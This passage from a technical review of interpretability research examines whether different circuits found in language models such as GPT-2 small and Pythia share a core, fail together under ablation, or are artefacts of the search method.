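The researchers also ran the penalised search 20 times on the IOI task. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. The researchers take this as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

Eleven connections were common to every circuit. This is more than expected by chance, since twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. The number is still small, which is not surprising because it can't grow as more circuits are added. The 11 connections alone did the task with over 90% accuracy.

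The researchers then looked for the smallest set of these connections that still worked, and found a chain of three:

input → first MLP block → head 7 in layer 10 → output

This chain alone picked the right name in 86.7% of sentences. Removing its three connections lowered the average accuracy of the 20 circuits to 52.3%, close to chance, and the full model's accuracy to 31.2%. So circuits that share very few connections can still fail when the same few connections are removed, and the full model fails with them. Losing shared connections is therefore a likely reason the second circuit in the earlier pair did not take over.

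Head 7 in layer 10, the stronger of the two suppressing heads, normally lowers the right name's score, but it probably has a different effect in the chain. There it receives information about the words in the sentence but none about where to attend, so it may spread its attention evenly. An IOI sentence contains the wrong name twice and the right name once. If the head lowers each word's score in proportion to how often the word appears, the right name ends up with the higher score. The chain would then reach the right answer in a way that the full model does not rely on, and it could not distinguish the two names if the right name also appeared twice.

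The researchers argue that even these three connections are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is strange for a chain, because removing one connection already breaks it, and removing a second should have little further effect. The second removal must lower accuracy in some other way, so the result does not show what the chain contributes to the full model.

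They also searched for circuits that avoided all three connections. None of these circuits exceeded 80% accuracy on the full IOI task, but the searches did find accurate circuits when every sentence had the names in the same order. In those sentences, the right name is always the first one mentioned, or always the second, so a circuit could answer by position without detecting which name is repeated. Because that task is easier, the result is weak evidence that a model can do the full task without the core.

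### What the theorem assumes

The paper also gives a theorem about when circuits with little overlap can be equally accurate. Let Jₑ(x) be the approximate effect on the model's logits of keeping connection e on input x. The theorem assumes that there are two sets of connections, A and B, that have little overlap and nearly equal total effects. For every input and every logit,

|sum of Jₑ(x) over A − sum of Jₑ(x) over B| ≤ δ

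It also assumes that the full model's highest logit exceeds the second-highest by at least γ, and that each circuit's logits stay within δ of the full model's, where δ is less than γ/2. Replacing the full model with either circuit can then lower the highest logit by at most δ and raise any other by at most δ. The gap shrinks by at most 2δ, which is less than γ, so both circuits give the same answers as the full model.

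The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that a language model contains the matching sets. The paper tries to justify this assumption with a counting argument. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable combinations of outputs, at least two circuits must have nearly the same outputs.

For a model the size of GPT-2 small, this argument works only for a small number of sentences. The proof uses a simplified graph with one connection for each head and MLP block, or 12 × 13 = 156 in total, which allows 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If each output is reduced to the two names' logits, with only two levels for each, there are 4 possible outputs per sentence and 4⁷⁸ = 2¹⁵⁶ possible combinations for 78 sentences. Counting therefore can't guarantee that two circuits match on 78 or more sentences. With fewer sentences, it guarantees only that two circuits match each other, and both could be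 wrong.

The theorem also covers only the task's own inputs, so it gives no guarantee once noise changes the inputs or the internal values.

### Different circuits with a shared core

Makou and colleagues tested whether differences in structure lead to differences in behaviour. They used a copying task in which the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The words came from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from a mixed control group. They studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and ran an automated search three times for each model in each of the five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

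The circuits were less consistent in larger models. Two circuits found with words from the same band overlapped by 80% on average in the smallest model and 38% in the largest. Using words from different bands lowered these figures only slightly, to 76% and 37%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search, not from changing the words.

Circuits from repeated searches were nearly interchangeable. When the researchers tested a circuit on examples from another search in the same band, its accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own examples, depending on the model.

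Swapping circuits between bands usually worked too, but less evenly. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, which contained most of the connections in the others. So these circuits are not interchangeable on every input, even if they use the same mechanism.

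The researchers next looked for a core of connections shared across conditions. On their own, the connections that appeared in all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding the connections that appeared in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, a core defined the same way also recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

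Circuits that share a core are likely to fail together when damage reaches that core. How likely depends on which connections each circuit needs, so the percentage of overlap isn't enough to predict it. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each, four of them shared, and each connection breaks independently with a probability of 0.1%. If each circuit needs all its connections, it fails 9.5% of the time, and the correlation between the two circuits' failures is only 0.04. If each circuit needs only the four shared connections, one never fails without the other, and the correlation is 1.

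The 20 IOI circuits resemble the second case, since cutting three shared connections disabled most of them. The copying circuits are probably in between. A connection can belong to their core even if it is missing from the circuits for two of the five conditions, so damaging it might leave those circuits intact.

Makou and colleagues also removed each circuit from its full model. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. No other pathway took over here either, although repeated searches had found quite different circuits in the same models. As in the animacy test, the removed connections carried misleading values that any surviving pathway would have had to outweigh.

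### Do the circuits fail on the same inputs?

Makou and colleagues compared the circuits' answers example by example, which comes closer to measuring correlated failure than comparing average accuracy does. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. Circuits from different bands agreed 1 to 3 percentage points more often than circuits from the same band.

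These agreement figures are about what independent errors would produce. The circuits in these four models averaged between 88% and 96% accuracy on their own band. With independent errors, two circuits that are each 88% accurate would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and two that are each 96% accurate would agree on 92%.

This does not establish that the errors are independent. Some circuits were less accurate on other bands, so those pairs would be expected to agree less often by chance. A correction for chance, such as the error consistency measure described earlier, has to use each pair's accuracy on the examples being compared. Until someone makes that correction, the 78% to 93% agreement is not good evidence that the circuits fail on the same inputs.

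The comparison also used undamaged circuits and ordinary inputs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* did apply the same damage to 20 circuits, but the 52.3% is an average across them. It shows that the circuits degrade together, but not whether they get the same sentences wrong. Neither result measures whether the errors of several circuits correlate under a perturbation.

### Damage that spreads to other tasks

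Two circuits can also fail together because both use parts that the model needs for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, using circuits for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard versions of the ARC science exam.

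For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers scored every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components they kept for at least half the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and again with individual MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate a component's importance without removing it.

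They then set each circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks. The table gives the accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit, minus the average loss when they removed another task's circuit. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
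| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit usually damaged performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. The two Gemma models under RelP were partial exceptions. Neuron-level circuits were much more task-specific in every model. Mean ablation gave similar results.

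The results also differed by task. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the neuron-level circuit for addition eliminated the model's accuracy on addition. For the colour task and both versions of ARC, removing the task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 55% to 72% of its original value. Removing another task's neurons lowered accuracy on these four tasks by 26% to 31% of its original value. Boolean logic and IOI showed no such difference, and removing the IOI neurons did not lower accuracy on IOI at all.

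Addition also stood out when the researchers removed only the larger components (heads and MLP blocks) that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. Here they used a stricter definition of a circuit, which required a component to appear in every example. When addition's components were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the removal reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

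The lack of specificity reflects how many components the circuits share. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, 14 of them MLP blocks. If one of these components fails, circuits for unrelated tasks can fail too. Two circuits for the same task might therefore fail together even if they share no components specific to that task.

This matters for the IOI circuits because their three-connection core begins with the input to the first MLP block, which probably serves many tasks. Testing whether removing either IOI circuit also disables unrelated tasks would show how much of the 46% result is specific to IOI.

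On a typical task, the neuron-level circuits contained about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on any one example, while circuits made of heads and MLP blocks contained 78% to 89% of the high-scoring components. A neuron-level circuit can matter for a task on average but leave out most of what the model uses on a given input, so it may be a poor guide to which inputs the model will fail on.

### Could the search be creating the circuits?

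When repeated searches find different circuits, the search may be assembling circuits that the full model does not use. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches of the same band. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also tested a search that removes connections one at a time. Changing only the order in which this search examined the heads within a layer produced IOI circuits that averaged 353 connections but had only 174 in common.

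The choice of method can matter more than the choice of task. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of 23% when made of heads and MLP blocks, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Méloux and colleagues raised a more basic problem in 2025 when they reported that circuit searches can find circuits even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

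Some of this instability comes from using too weak a search criterion. In one comparison in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, when IOI circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34%. When circuits only had to favour the right name, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%. More circuits can pick the right name than can also reproduce the rest of the model's predictions.

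Makou and colleagues have good replies to the objection for their own circuits. They compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit did better than all 100. They also tested whether their method could detect mechanisms that really were different, by training small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components.

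Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. But in the copying task, connections found in only one frequency band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. The method can therefore distinguish two different mechanisms from two versions of the same mechanism, at least in small models.

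These replies are less convincing for the circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Makou and colleagues' search deletes only connections whose removal barely changes the model's output. The penalised search adjusts about 32,500 scores to get the right answer with the rest of the network set to zero, so it has much more freedom to assemble a route that the full model does not use. The chain through the suppressing head may be such a route. Comparing the circuits with random sets of connections can't rule this out, because an optimised search can find combinations that random sampling would almost never produce. Running the same search on GPT-2 small with shuffled weights would be a stronger check.

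Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures perform the same function, and Makou and colleagues apply the term to circuits. They distinguish a model that contains several mechanisms from a search that returns different subsets of one mechanism, and note that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could provide evidence specific to several mechanisms. The removals so far point towards one mechanism, since removing one circuit disabled the task in both GPT-2 small and the Pythia models. The Pythia evidence is stronger because the search there did not select circuits for how much damage their removal would do.
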